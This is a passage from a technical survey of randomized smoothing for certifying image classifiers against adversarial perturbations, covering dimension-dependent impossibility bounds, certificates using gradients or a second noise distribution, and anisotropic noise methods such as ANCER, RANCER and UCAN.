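In one dimension, this forces the noise to spread out. Suppose a shift of length L changes no region's probability by more than Δ. Divide the line into intervals of length L. Any two of them differ in probability by at most Δ, and intervals far from the centre hold almost no probability. So no interval of length L can hold more than Δ of the probability, and the noise must cover at least 1/Δ such intervals.

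In d dimensions, Blum and colleagues found at least d/2 mutually perpendicular attacks, each of which changes at least half of the input numbers by r, up or down. Each attack has a Euclidean length of at least r√(d/2), and the noise has to spread out along all of them. Adding up the squared sizes by the Pythagorean theorem gives, for an ℓ∞ adversary,

σ² ≥ r²d(1 − Δ) / (800Δ²).

For other norms with p of at least 2, d^(1 − 2/p) replaces d. Blum and colleagues also showed that the variance must grow at this rate in 99% of the coordinates, by removing the noisiest coordinate and repeating the argument.

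Gaussian noise meets the requirement with σ of order r√d/Δ, so the dependence on d cannot be improved. The constant is very loose, and Blum and colleagues did not try to optimize it. For a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet and a gap of 0.5, the inequality only requires a σ of at least 0.61, while Gaussian noise needs a σ of 18. The linear-classifier argument gives a much stronger lower bound of 8.6 for symmetric noise.

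Blum and colleagues also concluded, misleadingly, that noise with independent coordinates must be heavy-tailed. Their theorem requires large values to be likely enough at one particular size but does not restrict the tail beyond it, so a sufficiently wide Gaussian satisfies the theorem even though its tails are light.

*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also bounds the size of the noise, but for a different notion of robustness. It requires the Rényi divergence between the original and shifted noise, divided by the order of the divergence, to stay below a constant for every order and every allowed attack. It measures noise by the expected size of the largest coordinate, which must grow at least as fast as r√d against an ℓ∞ adversary and be at least of order r against an ℓ2 adversary. Gaussian noise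 exceeds both lower bounds by a factor of order √(log d). This factor grows very slowly with d, and √(log d) is 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on ImageNet.

Zheng and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with noise whose density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ). They found the ℓ∞ radius at which certified accuracy was between 40% and 60%. With Gaussian noise, this radius was about 1.5/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.28/255 on ImageNet. With the other noise, it was 0.04/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002/255 on ImageNet.

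Their lower bounds do not apply to all certificates. Under uniform noise on a cube, every attack makes the Rényi divergence infinite, so this noise never counts as robust by their definition. Yet it certifies positive radii, and it performed best against an ℓ1 adversary in the 2020 experiments.

### Smoothing as a map from images to distributions

A lower bound on noise limits classification only if we know how much noise a classifier can tolerate, so Yang and colleagues included a minimum accuracy in their theorem. They also allowed the noise to differ between inputs, in which case there is a further limit on how fast its variance can change.

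Let q_x be the distribution of noisy images that a smoothing scheme produces from the input x. Yang and colleagues call a scheme useful, with parameters r, s and b, if it meets two conditions:

- **Robustness:** if x and y are less than r apart, every base classifier that returns a class with probability at least 1/2 + s under q_x returns it with probability at least 1/2 under q_y.
- **Accuracy:** if x and y are at least 1 apart, some base classifier returns a class with probabilities that differ by at least b between q_x and q_y.

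Distances are in the adversary's norm. The theorem limits how large r can be for given s and b, and its proof treats the scheme as a map that sends each image to a distribution:

1. Robustness keeps the distributions of nearby images close together. The growth function rises fastest at the start, because the worst base classifier uses the most damaging errors first. Yang and colleagues use this to show that the total variation distance between q_x and q_y is at most 2s.
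2. Accuracy keeps the distributions of distant images apart, at a total variation distance of at least b.
3. Total variation is half the integral of the absolute difference between two densities, so distributions have the geometry of an ℓ1 space. Known results on metric embeddings turn the scheme into a linear map from the space of images to a finite-dimensional space with nearly this geometry. The map's distortion, the ratio between its largest and smallest stretching of distances, is at most of order (s/b)^(1/4)/r.
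4. A property called cotype sets a minimum distortion for any such map. Combining the two bounds on the distortion limits r.

Cotype describes what happens when we add vectors with random signs. The cotype-2 constant C₂ of a norm is the smallest C for which

average of ‖±x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± x_n‖ ≥ (1/C) √(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_n‖²)

holds for every choice of vectors. In an ℓ1 space, C₂ is a constant that does not depend on the dimension. In ℓ∞ it is at least √d. We can see this by taking the d unit vectors along the coordinate axes. Every signed sum has entries of 1 and −1, so its ℓ∞ norm is 1, while the square root on the right is √d.

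A linear map into the ℓ1-like space has to reconcile these two facts. If it keeps the d unit vectors at a length of about 1, their signed sums must have an average length of order √d in the new space. But the same sums have length 1 in the original space, so the map stretches some vectors about √d times as much as others. The general result is

r ≤ K (s/b)^(1/4) / C₂,

where K is a universal constant. For the ℓp norms, C₂ is at least of order max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)), so the radius is at most of order

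min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

This is 1/√d for ℓ∞ and a constant for ℓ1 and ℓ2.

The Gaussian radius has the same order for every p when σ is fixed, and Yang and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise is optimal up to constants for all p from 1 to infinity. For p of at least 2, Gaussian noise also meets the accuracy condition, because two images at ℓp distance 1 are at least 1 apart in Euclidean distance. For p below 2, the condition as written fails. Changing every coordinate by 1/d gives an ℓ1 distance of 1 but a Euclidean distance of only 1/√d, which is too small to detect under Gaussian noise of fixed σ when d is large. Uniform noise on a cube meets the ℓ1 condition at a fixed width, because the total variation distance between the noise distribution and its shift by any v is at least 1 − exp(−‖v‖₁/(2λ)). Its ℓ1 radius is also independent of d, so the order in the theorem is attainable for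 ℓ1.

### How mild the accuracy condition is

Yang and colleagues call their accuracy condition very mild because the base classifier that distinguishes the two images can be arbitrary. If no classifier can distinguish the noisy images, no other statistical test can either.

But the condition applies to every pair of inputs at distance 1 or more, including pairs that an image classifier does not need to distinguish. Under the ℓ∞ norm, one such pair is two copies of a photograph that differ only in a single colour value, which is 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. With Gaussian noise at σ = 7, the total variation distance between their noisy versions is only 0.06. Two different photographs usually differ in most pixels. If every colour value differs by 0.1, the Euclidean distance between two ImageNet images is 39, and the total variation distance between their noisy versions at the same σ is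 0.99.

If the condition covered only pairs that differ noticeably in a fixed share of their pixels, Gaussian noise with σ proportional to √d would satisfy it, and its ℓ∞ radius would not shrink as d grows. The limit therefore depends heavily on preserving differences in single pixels.

Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels on a side and raised σ in the same proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar at all three sizes. Blum and colleagues rightly took this as support for a radius proportional to σ/√d. It also means that the networks remained accurate despite the extra noise, so quadrupling d barely reduced the ℓ∞ radius. We would expect this from Cohen and colleagues' result that an image of twice the width and height can take twice the noise.

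Enlarging a photograph adds no detail, however, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet often differ in fine detail. ImageNet photographs are seven times as wide as those in CIFAR-10. If a classifier needed only a 32-by-32 thumbnail, made by averaging blocks of pixels, it could use σ = 7 and certify the same 10.7/255 at ρ = 0.99 as on CIFAR-10. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension in a similar way. Existing classifiers gain much less from resolution. Hedayatnia and colleagues' 2025 systems certified 47% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 1 and 40% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 2. At roughly similar accuracy, the radius was about twice as large on ImageNet, but keeping the ℓ∞ radius constant would have required a factor of seven. The comparison is rough because the two datasets pose different tasks, but results on real photographs seem to fall well between the theorem's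 worst case and the thumbnail case.

### What the theorems leave open

Yang and colleagues' theorem gives little information about constant factors. It does not specify K, and the fourth root also makes its upper limit loose near ρ = 1/2, where dividing s by 16 makes the Gaussian radius 16 times smaller but only halves the limit.

The proof also requires s/b to be at most 1/162. Since b cannot exceed 1, the proof covers only values of ρ up to about 0.506. The linear-classifier argument covers the higher values, including ρ = 0.99, for fixed symmetric noise, but not for noise that varies with the input. Yang and colleagues' verbal summary is therefore broader than what they proved, because it rules out larger radii for all smoothing techniques that use only ρ.

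They stated the theorem for two classes and left open whether an equally strong limit holds for more. Existing certificates cannot use this gap to avoid the limit, because they are computed from only the two most likely classes and bound the change in each separately. A certificate that used the probabilities of many classes jointly might do better.

Certificates that measure more than ρ, such as the 2022 double-sampling method of Li and colleagues, are outside the theorem altogether.

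## Certificates that use more than one probability, 2020–2026

A certificate computed from ρ alone must hold for every base classifier with that ρ, including a half-space that may fail under much smaller perturbations than the actual network. A second measurement can rule out such worst cases and enlarge the certified radius without changing the smoothed classifier. Researchers have used either the gradient of the vote or the base classifier's accuracy under a second noise distribution. Using a second noise distribution can in theory give ℓ2 radii that grow with image size, but in practice sampling error has limited the gains to a few percentage points.

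### How large the gap can be

Suppose a base classifier for CIFAR-10 images is right whenever the noise vector is shorter than some length T and wrong whenever it is longer. With Gaussian noise and T chosen so that ρ = 0.9, the tight radius is 1.28σ, but the smoothed classifier withstands every perturbation up to about 10σ.

In 3,072 dimensions, a random noise vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed perturbation, so the squared length of their sum is close to the sum of their squared lengths. The squared length of the noise is typically about σ²d, and T² is about 100σ² larger. A perturbation therefore needs a length of about 10σ to push half the noisy images outside the ball. The half-space classifier fails at 1.28σ. Because both classifiers have the same ρ, a certificate based on ρ alone must give the smaller radius for both.

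### Adding the gradient of the vote

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, also measured how the winner's probability changes as the input starts to move. Under Gaussian noise, the gradient of this probability is

G = E[ δ · 1{f(x + δ) = c} ] / σ²,

where the indicator is 1 when f returns the winning class c and 0 otherwise. Estimating it takes only noise vectors and votes, not derivatives of the network. The certificate then solves

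minimize the winner's probability at x + v, over all base classifiers

subject to the probability at x being ρ and its gradient at x being G.

A generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma from 1952 gives the solution. When only ρ is known, the worst classifier is right wherever the likelihood ratio is below a constant. When the gradient is also known, it is right wherever the ratio is below a linear function of the noise. The most damaging ℓ2 attack moves directly against the gradient. In that direction the likelihood ratio is an exponential curve, which lies below a straight line only between two crossing points. The worst classifier is therefore right only inside a slab between two parallel planes.

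Let the planes be at positions w₁σ and w₂σ along the attack, with w₁ on the side the attack moves towards, and let φ be the standard normal density. The certified radius is rσ, where

Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = ρ,

φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ‖G‖₂,

Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = 1/2.

(The paper prints the second equation with the opposite sign.) If the gradient is as large as ρ allows, the far plane moves off to infinity, leaving the half-space and the usual radius. A smaller gradient means that some errors must lie on the far side, where the attack moves away from them. The equations give these radii, in units of σ:

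| Gradient | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Half the largest | 0.39 | 1.43 | 2.43 |
| Zero | 0.68 | 1.64 | 2.58 |

The classifier that is correct inside a ball has zero gradient at the centre, so its certified radius at ρ = 0.9 rises from 1.28σ to 1.64σ. This is still far below 10σ.

The gradient is also hard to measure. Estimating all its components would take about 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image, but the ℓ2 certificate needs only its length. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore estimate the squared length, which takes far fewer samples, by averaging over two separate batches of noise and taking the inner product of the averages. With 200,000 samples, however, their error formula gives an upper bound on the length of at least about 0.04/σ, even if the true gradient is zero. At ρ = 0.99 the length cannot exceed 0.027/σ anyway,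 so the measurement does not rule out any possible length.

### Gains by norm

The gradient helps more against other adversaries, because it shows the direction in which the classifier is weak. Take a linear base classifier whose 3,072 weights all have the same size, with its boundary at distance R. The certificate from ρ alone is a ball with an ℓ1 radius of R, but an attack that changes a single number needs a length of 55R to reach the boundary. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, ρ and the gradient together leave only one possible base classifier, so the certified region becomes the entire half-space on the correct side.

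They tested the method on Cohen and colleagues' trained networks. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved substantially against an ℓ1 adversary and against an ℓ2 adversary who can change only the red channel, but the gain against a general ℓ2 adversary was marginal. The ℓ∞ certificate requires the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Estimating this sum still takes a number of samples proportional to d, and 4 million samples per image produced only a small gain. Uniform noise remained better for ℓ1 but performs poorly for ℓ2, so the method's main advantage is that it gives one Gaussian-smoothed classifier good guarantees against several adversaries.

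Higher derivatives would improve the certificate further. Under Gaussian noise, the vote's derivatives of every order at one input determine the vote at all other inputs, and therefore the exact region where the winner keeps its majority. This region could be found in principle, but the number of derivatives grows rapidly with their order.

*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine and colleagues, 2020) also uses the size of the gradient and has slabs as worst cases. In their 2022 work on double sampling, Li and colleagues judged that both methods gave relatively marginal practical improvements for the number of samples they required.

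### The gradient in regression

The idea has since been more successful for models that predict a number instead of a class. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, average a model's predictions over Gaussian noise and certify that an attack cannot move this average by more than a tolerance ε. If C is the variance of the predictions under the noise, the variance alone gives the radius

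R = σ √( log(1 + ε²/C) ).

With the gradient G of the averaged prediction, the largest shift that an attack of length R can cause is

R‖G‖₂ + √( C − σ²‖G‖₂² ) · √( e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ² ).

The first term is the effect of the known linear trend. The second term bounds everything else, using only the variance that the trend does not explain. For short attacks, this bound grows with R² instead of R.

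Zhang and Frank tested another version, which also uses the mean and range of the predictions, on a network that estimates the angle of a rotated handwritten digit. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.090 without the gradient and 0.210 with it, compared with 0.120 for the best earlier method. The best noise level was σ = 0.06 without the gradient and 0.75 with it. For a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph, with a tolerance of six years, the average radius rose from 1.65 to 2.15.

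These guarantees are weaker than the usual ones for classifiers. The main comparisons use 90% confidence instead of 99.9%, and the confidence intervals rely on a large-sample approximation. In a separate test on 100 digits, an attack succeeded inside the certified radius for two of them. Zhang and Frank attribute this to estimation error. For most of the others, the shortest successful attack was two to five times as long as the certified radius.

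### A second noise distribution

In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022), Li and colleagues measured a second probability instead of a gradient. The smoothed classifier still uses only the original noise q. For certification, they also run the base classifier on images with a different noise q′ and record the probability ρ′ that it returns the winning class. If f(x + z) again stands for the probability of the winning class on a noisy image, the problem becomes

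minimize E_{q_v}[ f(x + z) ] over all f with values in [0, 1]

subject to E_q[ f(x + z) ] = ρ and E_{q′}[ f(x + z) ] = ρ′.

The four-cell example from the section on the Neyman–Pearson certificate shows how a second probability helps. At ρ = 0.8, the worst classifier erred on cell D and half of cell C, which gave an error of 0.55 after the shift. Now suppose q′ produces only images in cells B and D, and the classifier is always right on them. Its errors must then lie in A and C. The worst choice is all of C, which gives an error of 0.3 after the shift, so the answer is certified.

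The dual problem has one multiplier for each measured probability. For any numbers λ₁ and λ₂,

vote after v ≥ λ₁ρ + λ₂ρ′ − ∫ max( λ₁q + λ₂q′ − q_v, 0 ).

Setting λ₂ = 0 recovers the bound from ρ alone. Li and colleagues proved that the best pair of multipliers gives the exact minimum. The worst-case classifier is correct wherever q_v is below λ₁q + λ₂q′.

Their main choice for q′ is the original noise restricted to vectors no longer than T, so q′ is a constant multiple of q inside this ball and it is zero outside. The worst classifier follows the ordinary Neyman–Pearson rule, with one threshold inside the ball and another outside. One binary search finds the inside threshold from ρ′, and a second finds the outside threshold from the remaining probability. Since all the distributions are spherically symmetric, the calculation needs only one-dimensional integrals, which extend Yang and colleagues'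 level-set method. The calculation takes about 3 to 11 seconds per image, while running the network on the noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph takes about 200 seconds.

Sampling error needs more care with two probabilities. The lower confidence bound is always the worst case for a single probability, but it may not be for two, because a higher ρ′ at the same ρ means more errors outside the ball, where they might weaken the certificate more. Li and colleagues therefore compute a confidence interval for each probability and search for the worst pair within those intervals.

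In the two-class case, one extra probability can be enough to compute the exact radius. If q′ covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns the winning class, then ρ′ = 1, and the value of ρ implies that the region extends no further. Truncating the Gaussian noise at T gives such a q′ for the classifier that is correct inside a ball, and raises the certified radius from 1.28σ to 10σ. For a neural network, nobody knows the region, so q′ can only approximate it.

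### Radii that grow with the dimension

With ρ = 0.9 under Gaussian noise, the true radius of the classifier that is correct inside a ball grows in proportion to d^(1/4), from 10σ on CIFAR-10 to about 26.5σ on ImageNet. Li and colleagues proved that no certificate can give such a classifier a radius that grows as fast as √d under Gaussian noise. Nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have a length close to σ√d, which is only slightly less than the ball's radius T, so a fairly short attack pushes most of them out of the ball.

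They obtained faster growth with Zhang and colleagues' norm-power noise, which they call generalized Gaussian noise. They set the exponent k in its factor ‖z‖₂^(−k) between d − 30 and d. The length of the noise then varies as much as the length of Gaussian noise in at most 30 dimensions, and more than half the vectors are clearly shorter than σ√d.

The theorem also needs an assumption about the base classifier, called concentration. Take the length T that a fixed share of Gaussian noise vectors stays below. The base classifier must have zero probability of error on noise vectors no longer than T. For all sufficiently large d, double sampling then certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least

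0.02 σ√d,

which corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ for images of any size.

The constant is conservative. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used k = d − 8, for which half the noise vectors have a squared length below 0.918σ²d. If the classifier makes no errors within a distance σ√d of the original image, an attack must add 0.082σ²d to the squared length before half the noisy images can lie beyond that distance. The certified radius is therefore about 0.29σ√d, or 111σ, even if ρ is only 0.57.

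### Why the impossibility theorems still hold

The theorems from 2020 and 2021 limit certificates that must hold for every base classifier with a given ρ. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates the limit of Wu and colleagues for continuous symmetric noise as

ℓ2 radius < (5/√d) · Ψ⁻¹( ρ / (1 − 5·10⁻⁷) ),

where Ψ⁻¹(p) is the radius of the ball that contains a share p of the noise. In the ImageNet example, this ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ. Double sampling can reach 111σ because it excludes the classifiers that fail first. A half-space a few σ from the input makes errors on many noise vectors shorter than σ√d, which the concentration assumption rules out.

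The same reasoning applies to the d^(1/p − 1/2) limit in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. The larger radius depends on a property of the particular network and image, so it is not guaranteed for arbitrary classifiers.

It is harder to establish whether real networks have this property. Li and colleagues plotted a trained network's accuracy against the length of the noise for 100 ImageNet photographs, and concluded that a significant share may satisfy the assumption. But no finite sample can prove that the error probability is zero. If all 50,000 samples from the restricted noise are classified correctly, the lower bound on ρ′ is 0.99985, so up to 0.015% of the restricted noise could still cause errors. If those errors all lay far out in the direction of the attack, a perturbation of about 3.6σ would bring half the noise into the error region in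 any dimension. In Li and colleagues' simulations, sampling error also quickly suppressed the √d growth of the radius, although the radius stayed larger than the one from ρ alone.

### Results on images

Li and colleagues compared the two certificates on the same networks, with the same generalized Gaussian noise and 100,000 samples per image. Double sampling used half of these for each probability. The networks in the table had been trained to give consistent predictions on different noisy copies of an image. The entries are certified accuracies in percent on 1,000 test images, first from ρ alone and then with double sampling:

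| Dataset | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.5 → 97.5 | 92.3 → 93.5 | 67.5 → 71.8 | 35.6 → 41.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.9 → 52.5 | 32.3 → 35.2 | 19.0 → 20.9 | 13.8 → 15.3 |
| ImageNet | 49.8 → 52.4 | 36.8 → 39.3 | 25.6 → 28.1 | 19.1 → 22.6 |

Cutting the noise off at T worked less well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than narrowing it, so these results use a narrower version of the same noise for q′ on those two datasets. Li and colleagues suggest that the concentration assumption fits ImageNet better than it fits the other two.

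The gains are consistent, but ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training and the standard certificate still gave similar or slightly higher certified accuracy. Li and colleagues point out that existing training methods were designed for the standard certificate. In one experiment, double sampling roughly doubled the radii for an ImageNet network that was trained on Gaussian noise but smoothed with generalized Gaussian noise. Training on the generalized noise improved both certificates but reduced the difference between them.

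### The exponent, and noise matched to the certificate

The best noise depends on what the certificate measures. Varying the length of the noise vectors does not increase the ℓ2 radius when the certificate uses only ρ, but it makes the radius grow as √d when the certificate uses double sampling and the classifier is concentrated.

*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* tested this dependence by replacing the square in the Gaussian exponent with an adjustable power η. The first family, exponential standard Gaussian noise, has density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂^η/(2s^η)). Changing η at a fixed σ made almost no difference to the certificates, with either single or double sampling. In high dimension, nearly all samples from these distributions lie in the same thin shell, and the formula for the certified radius converges to the Gaussian one.

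The second family, exponential general Gaussian noise, also has the factor ‖z‖₂^(−k), and here η matters for double sampling. If the concentration assumption holds, a smaller η gives a larger radius. The calculation for ImageNet with k = d − 8 and no errors up to a length of σ√d shows by how much:

| η | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 σ√d |
| 2 (generalized Gaussian) | 0.29 σ√d |
| 1 | 0.43 σ√d |

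A smaller η gives the noise a heavier tail, so at equal σ the typical noise vector is shorter and leaves more room inside the ball for the adversarial perturbation.

The order reverses for real networks, which satisfy the assumption only imperfectly, and a larger η gives higher certified accuracy. This is probably because shorter noise vectors bring the possible errors inside the ball closer to the input, where a shorter attack can reach them. Adjusting η raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4% over the original double-sampling method.

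## Noise stretched along chosen directions, 2021–2026

The noises compared so far have the same scale at every pixel, although a classifier may depend heavily on some parts of an image and not at all on others. Anisotropic noise, whose scale differs by direction, can be narrow where it would hide features the classifier depends on and wide elsewhere. Its certificate follows from the isotropic one by a change of variables and covers a stretched region instead of a ball. Researchers have reported very large gains from such noise, but many of these gains are in the volume of the certified region, which is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who can choose the direction.

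### From a ball to an ellipsoid

Let the noise be δ = Aε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate and A is an invertible matrix. The covariance of δ is then Σ = AAᵀ. Now define a new base classifier that takes a vector u and returns f(x + Au). Smoothing it with ε at u = 0 gives the same votes as smoothing f with δ at x, and an attack v on the image corresponds to an attack A⁻¹v on u. By the ordinary Gaussian certificate, the answer stays the same as long as A⁻¹v is shorter than Φ⁻¹(ρ), which means

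vᵀΣ⁻¹v < Φ⁻¹(ρ)².

This region is an ellipsoid. If the noise is independent in each coordinate, with scales s₁, …, s_d, the ellipsoid's half-axes have lengths sᵢΦ⁻¹(ρ). The ellipsoid is tight in the same sense as the ball, because the change of variables maps half-spaces to half-spaces.

The same substitution works for uniform noise on a box that extends from −λ_i to λ_i in coordinate i. The certificate then covers every attack with

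|v₁|/λ₁ + … + |v_d|/λ_d < 2ρ − 1.

This is a stretched cross-polytope, whose corners lie on the coordinate axes at distances λ_i(2ρ − 1).

In two dimensions with ρ = 0.9, Gaussian noise with scales 0.25 and 1.0 certifies an ellipse with half-axes of 0.32 and 1.28, while isotropic noise with a scale of 0.5 certifies a disc of radius 0.64. The two regions have the same area, but the largest disc inside the ellipse has a radius of 0.32, so the stretched noise has half the ℓ2 radius. At equal σ, here a root-mean-square scale of 0.73, isotropic noise would certify more than twice the area of the ellipse.

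Stretching can therefore enlarge the region only by raising ρ. Suppose the classifier depends only on the first coordinate and its output changes at a distance of 0.5. Under the isotropic noise, ρ is 0.84 and the certified disc has a radius of 0.5. Under the stretched noise, ρ rises to 0.98 and the half-axes are 0.5 and 2.0. The area is four times as large, but the ℓ2 radius is still 0.5 because that is the true distance to the boundary.

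### ANCER: maximizing the volume for each image

In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) derived both certificates by extending Salman and colleagues' argument about the slope of the vote. They proposed that one certificate is superior to another if its region contains the other's, with volume measuring how much larger it is. Because volumes in thousands of dimensions are unwieldy, they used the proxy radius, which is the geometric mean of the half-axes for an ellipsoid and the ordinary radius for a ball.

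ANCER chooses the scales separately for each image. For Gaussian noise, it solves

maximize Φ⁻¹(ρ) · (s₁s₂…s_d)^(1/d)

subject to min(s_i) · Φ⁻¹(ρ) ≥ r_iso,

where r_iso is the largest radius that isotropic noise can certify for that image. The constraint ensures that the ellipsoid contains the best isotropic ball. Changing any scale also changes ρ, so the search has to find pixels where wider noise does little harm.

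The exact problem is hard to solve, so Eiras and colleagues relax it. They add a multiple of the smallest half-axis to the objective and require every scale to be at least the best isotropic scale. They start from that isotropic noise and take 100 gradient steps, each using 100 noisy copies of the image. To differentiate the classifier's average scores with respect to the scales, they write the noise as a scale times a fixed random draw. They then certify the result using the standard procedure with fresh samples.

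The table shows their results for networks trained on Gaussian noise. The middle columns are certified accuracies in percent at the given ℓ2 radius, and the last two are averages over the test set, with wrong answers counted as zero:

| Dataset and noise | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | ℓ2 radius | Proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed isotropic | 51 | 27 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, isotropic, tuned per image | 62 | 39 | 14 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
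| CIFAR-10, ANCER | 77 | 53 | 17 | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| ImageNet, fixed isotropic | 56 | 41 | 19 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| ImageNet, isotropic, tuned per image | 59 | 46 | 24 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| ImageNet, ANCER | 70 | 62 | 42 | 1.81 | 1.98 |

The gain in ℓ2 radius is surprising because the isotropic method optimizes that radius directly. Gaussian noise with unequal scales is the sum of isotropic noise at the smallest scale and extra noise in the other coordinates. If we treat the extra noise as part of the base classifier, we get an ordinary Gaussian certificate at the smallest scale. If the extra noise does not raise ρ, isotropic noise at that scale would have done at least as well. So either the extra noise helped these networks, or the search often failed to find the best isotropic scale.

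With uniform noise and an ℓ1 adversary, ANCER increases the volume of the certified region but barely changes its ℓ1 radius. On ImageNet, the average ℓ1 radius was 0.729 with isotropic noise tuned per image and 0.730 with ANCER, while the average proxy radius rose from 0.73 to 1.51. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 radius rose from 0.95 to 0.98 and the proxy radius rose to 1.10.

The relaxed problem does not always preserve the isotropic ball, because wider noise can lower ρ even when no scale shrinks. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, which maximizes the certified radius during training, ANCER raised the average proxy radius from 1.01 to 1.48 but lowered certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1 from 40% to 34%.

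### Rotated and projected noise

ANCER's ellipsoids can stretch only along the pixel axes. An ellipsoid that is long in the direction of, say, a uniform change in brightness needs a covariance matrix with nonzero entries off the diagonal. Optimizing such a matrix directly takes too much computation, so *RANCER* (Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) fixes the directions first. It calculates the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the network's loss at the image, and uses its eigenvectors as axes. It then optimizes the scale along each axis, much as ANCER does. The Hessian has 3,072 rows for a CIFAR-10 image, but for an ImageNet photograph it would take about 90 gigabytes to store. The paper reports tests only on CIFAR-10, with better ℓ2 results than ANCER's.

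In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) keep only the directions in which the training images vary most. For CIFAR-10, these are the first 450 of 3,072 principal components. They reduce each input to these components, add isotropic Gaussian noise there, rebuild the image and classify it. Changes along the discarded directions don't affect the classifier's input, so the certified region is a ball in the 450 retained dimensions and unbounded in the others.

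Such a region has infinite volume, so Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part inside the cube of valid images, for which they prove a lower bound. Their median certified volume on CIFAR-10 was 10^−3175, compared with 10^−3881 for ANCER and 10^−4377 for standard smoothing. The difference from ANCER is 706 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.7 in each of the 3,072 dimensions. Balls with these three volumes would have radii of 1.24, 0.73 and 0.50. Ordinary accuracy was 86%, two percentage points below standard smoothing.

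The radii in the retained space were similar to those of standard smoothing, so the guarantee against ℓ2 attacks within that space is about as strong. However, ordinary networks are vulnerable in the discarded directions. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected network using only directions in which the images barely vary. With about four times the ℓ∞ budget of an unrestricted attack, this attack succeeded about as often, and people could still easily recognise the images.

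### UCAN: any noise and any norm

The change of variables does not depend on the noise being Gaussian. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, state it as a general theorem for a method they call UCAN. Suppose that noise ε certifies every attack with ‖v‖_p < R(ρ). Then the noise Aε + μ, for any invertible matrix A and any fixed offset μ, certifies every attack with

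‖A⁻¹v‖_p < R(ρ),

where ρ is now the winner's probability under the new noise. The offset costs nothing because adding a constant to every noisy copy only changes the base classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) had already derived an ℓ2 radius for Gaussian noise whose mean and scale can differ at every pixel.

For the two noises that ANCER uses, Hong and colleagues' theorem gives exactly the same ellipsoid and cross-polytope as ANCER. Their argument that their certificates are tighter because they avoid bounds on the slope is therefore wrong for these noises. The theorem's advantage is that it covers other noises, such as Laplace, without a new proof.

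UCAN offers three ways to choose the scales:

- A fixed pattern has little noise at the centre of the image, where the object usually is, and more towards the edges.
- A learned pattern for the whole dataset comes from a small network trained together with the classifier. The training rewards correct answers and either a large average scale, for volume, or a large smallest scale, for the ℓ2 radius.
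- A pattern for each image comes from small convolutional networks that read the image and produce first an offset and then a scale for every pixel.

Only the last choice greatly improved the ℓ2 radius. The learned dataset pattern improved it modestly, and the fixed pattern worsened the results on CIFAR-10, although both patterns helped when Hong and colleagues measured volume instead of radius. They explain that a low noise scale at important pixels improves accuracy but also shortens the smallest half-axis, which cancels much of the gain.

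With noise chosen for each image, UCAN's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77% at ℓ2 radius 1 and 68% at radius 2. ANCER's best networks reached 53% and 17%, though Hong and colleagues' table lists a weaker ANCER network with 34% and 11%. On ImageNet, UCAN's certified accuracy was 58% and 50% at the same radii, compared with 62% and 44% for ANCER.

The gains at large radii probably have little to do with stretching. In Hong and colleagues' settings, the isotropic noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the generator can only multiply it by factors below 1. With 100,000 samples, the radius is at most about 3.8 times the smallest scale. For the 38% of ImageNet photographs certified at radius 3.5, the noise must therefore have a scale between 0.92 and 1 at every pixel, which makes it almost isotropic. Isotropic smoothing with a standard network certified only 9% at that radius. The learned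 offset is a more likely cause, and Hong and colleagues observe that the generator produces large offsets to compensate for high noise. Because the generator computes these offsets from the unattacked image, the results hold only if the guarantee remains valid when noise is fitted to each input, which the next section examines.

### Covariance from neighbouring images

ANCER and UCAN choose the noise to enlarge the certificate. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) instead uses noise that resembles natural differences between images. For each input, the method finds the 500 nearest neighbours in a dataset and uses noise with their covariance, multiplied by σ². On portraits, this noise changes features such as the mouth, skin tone and hair, while isotropic noise of the same σ covers the face in speckle.

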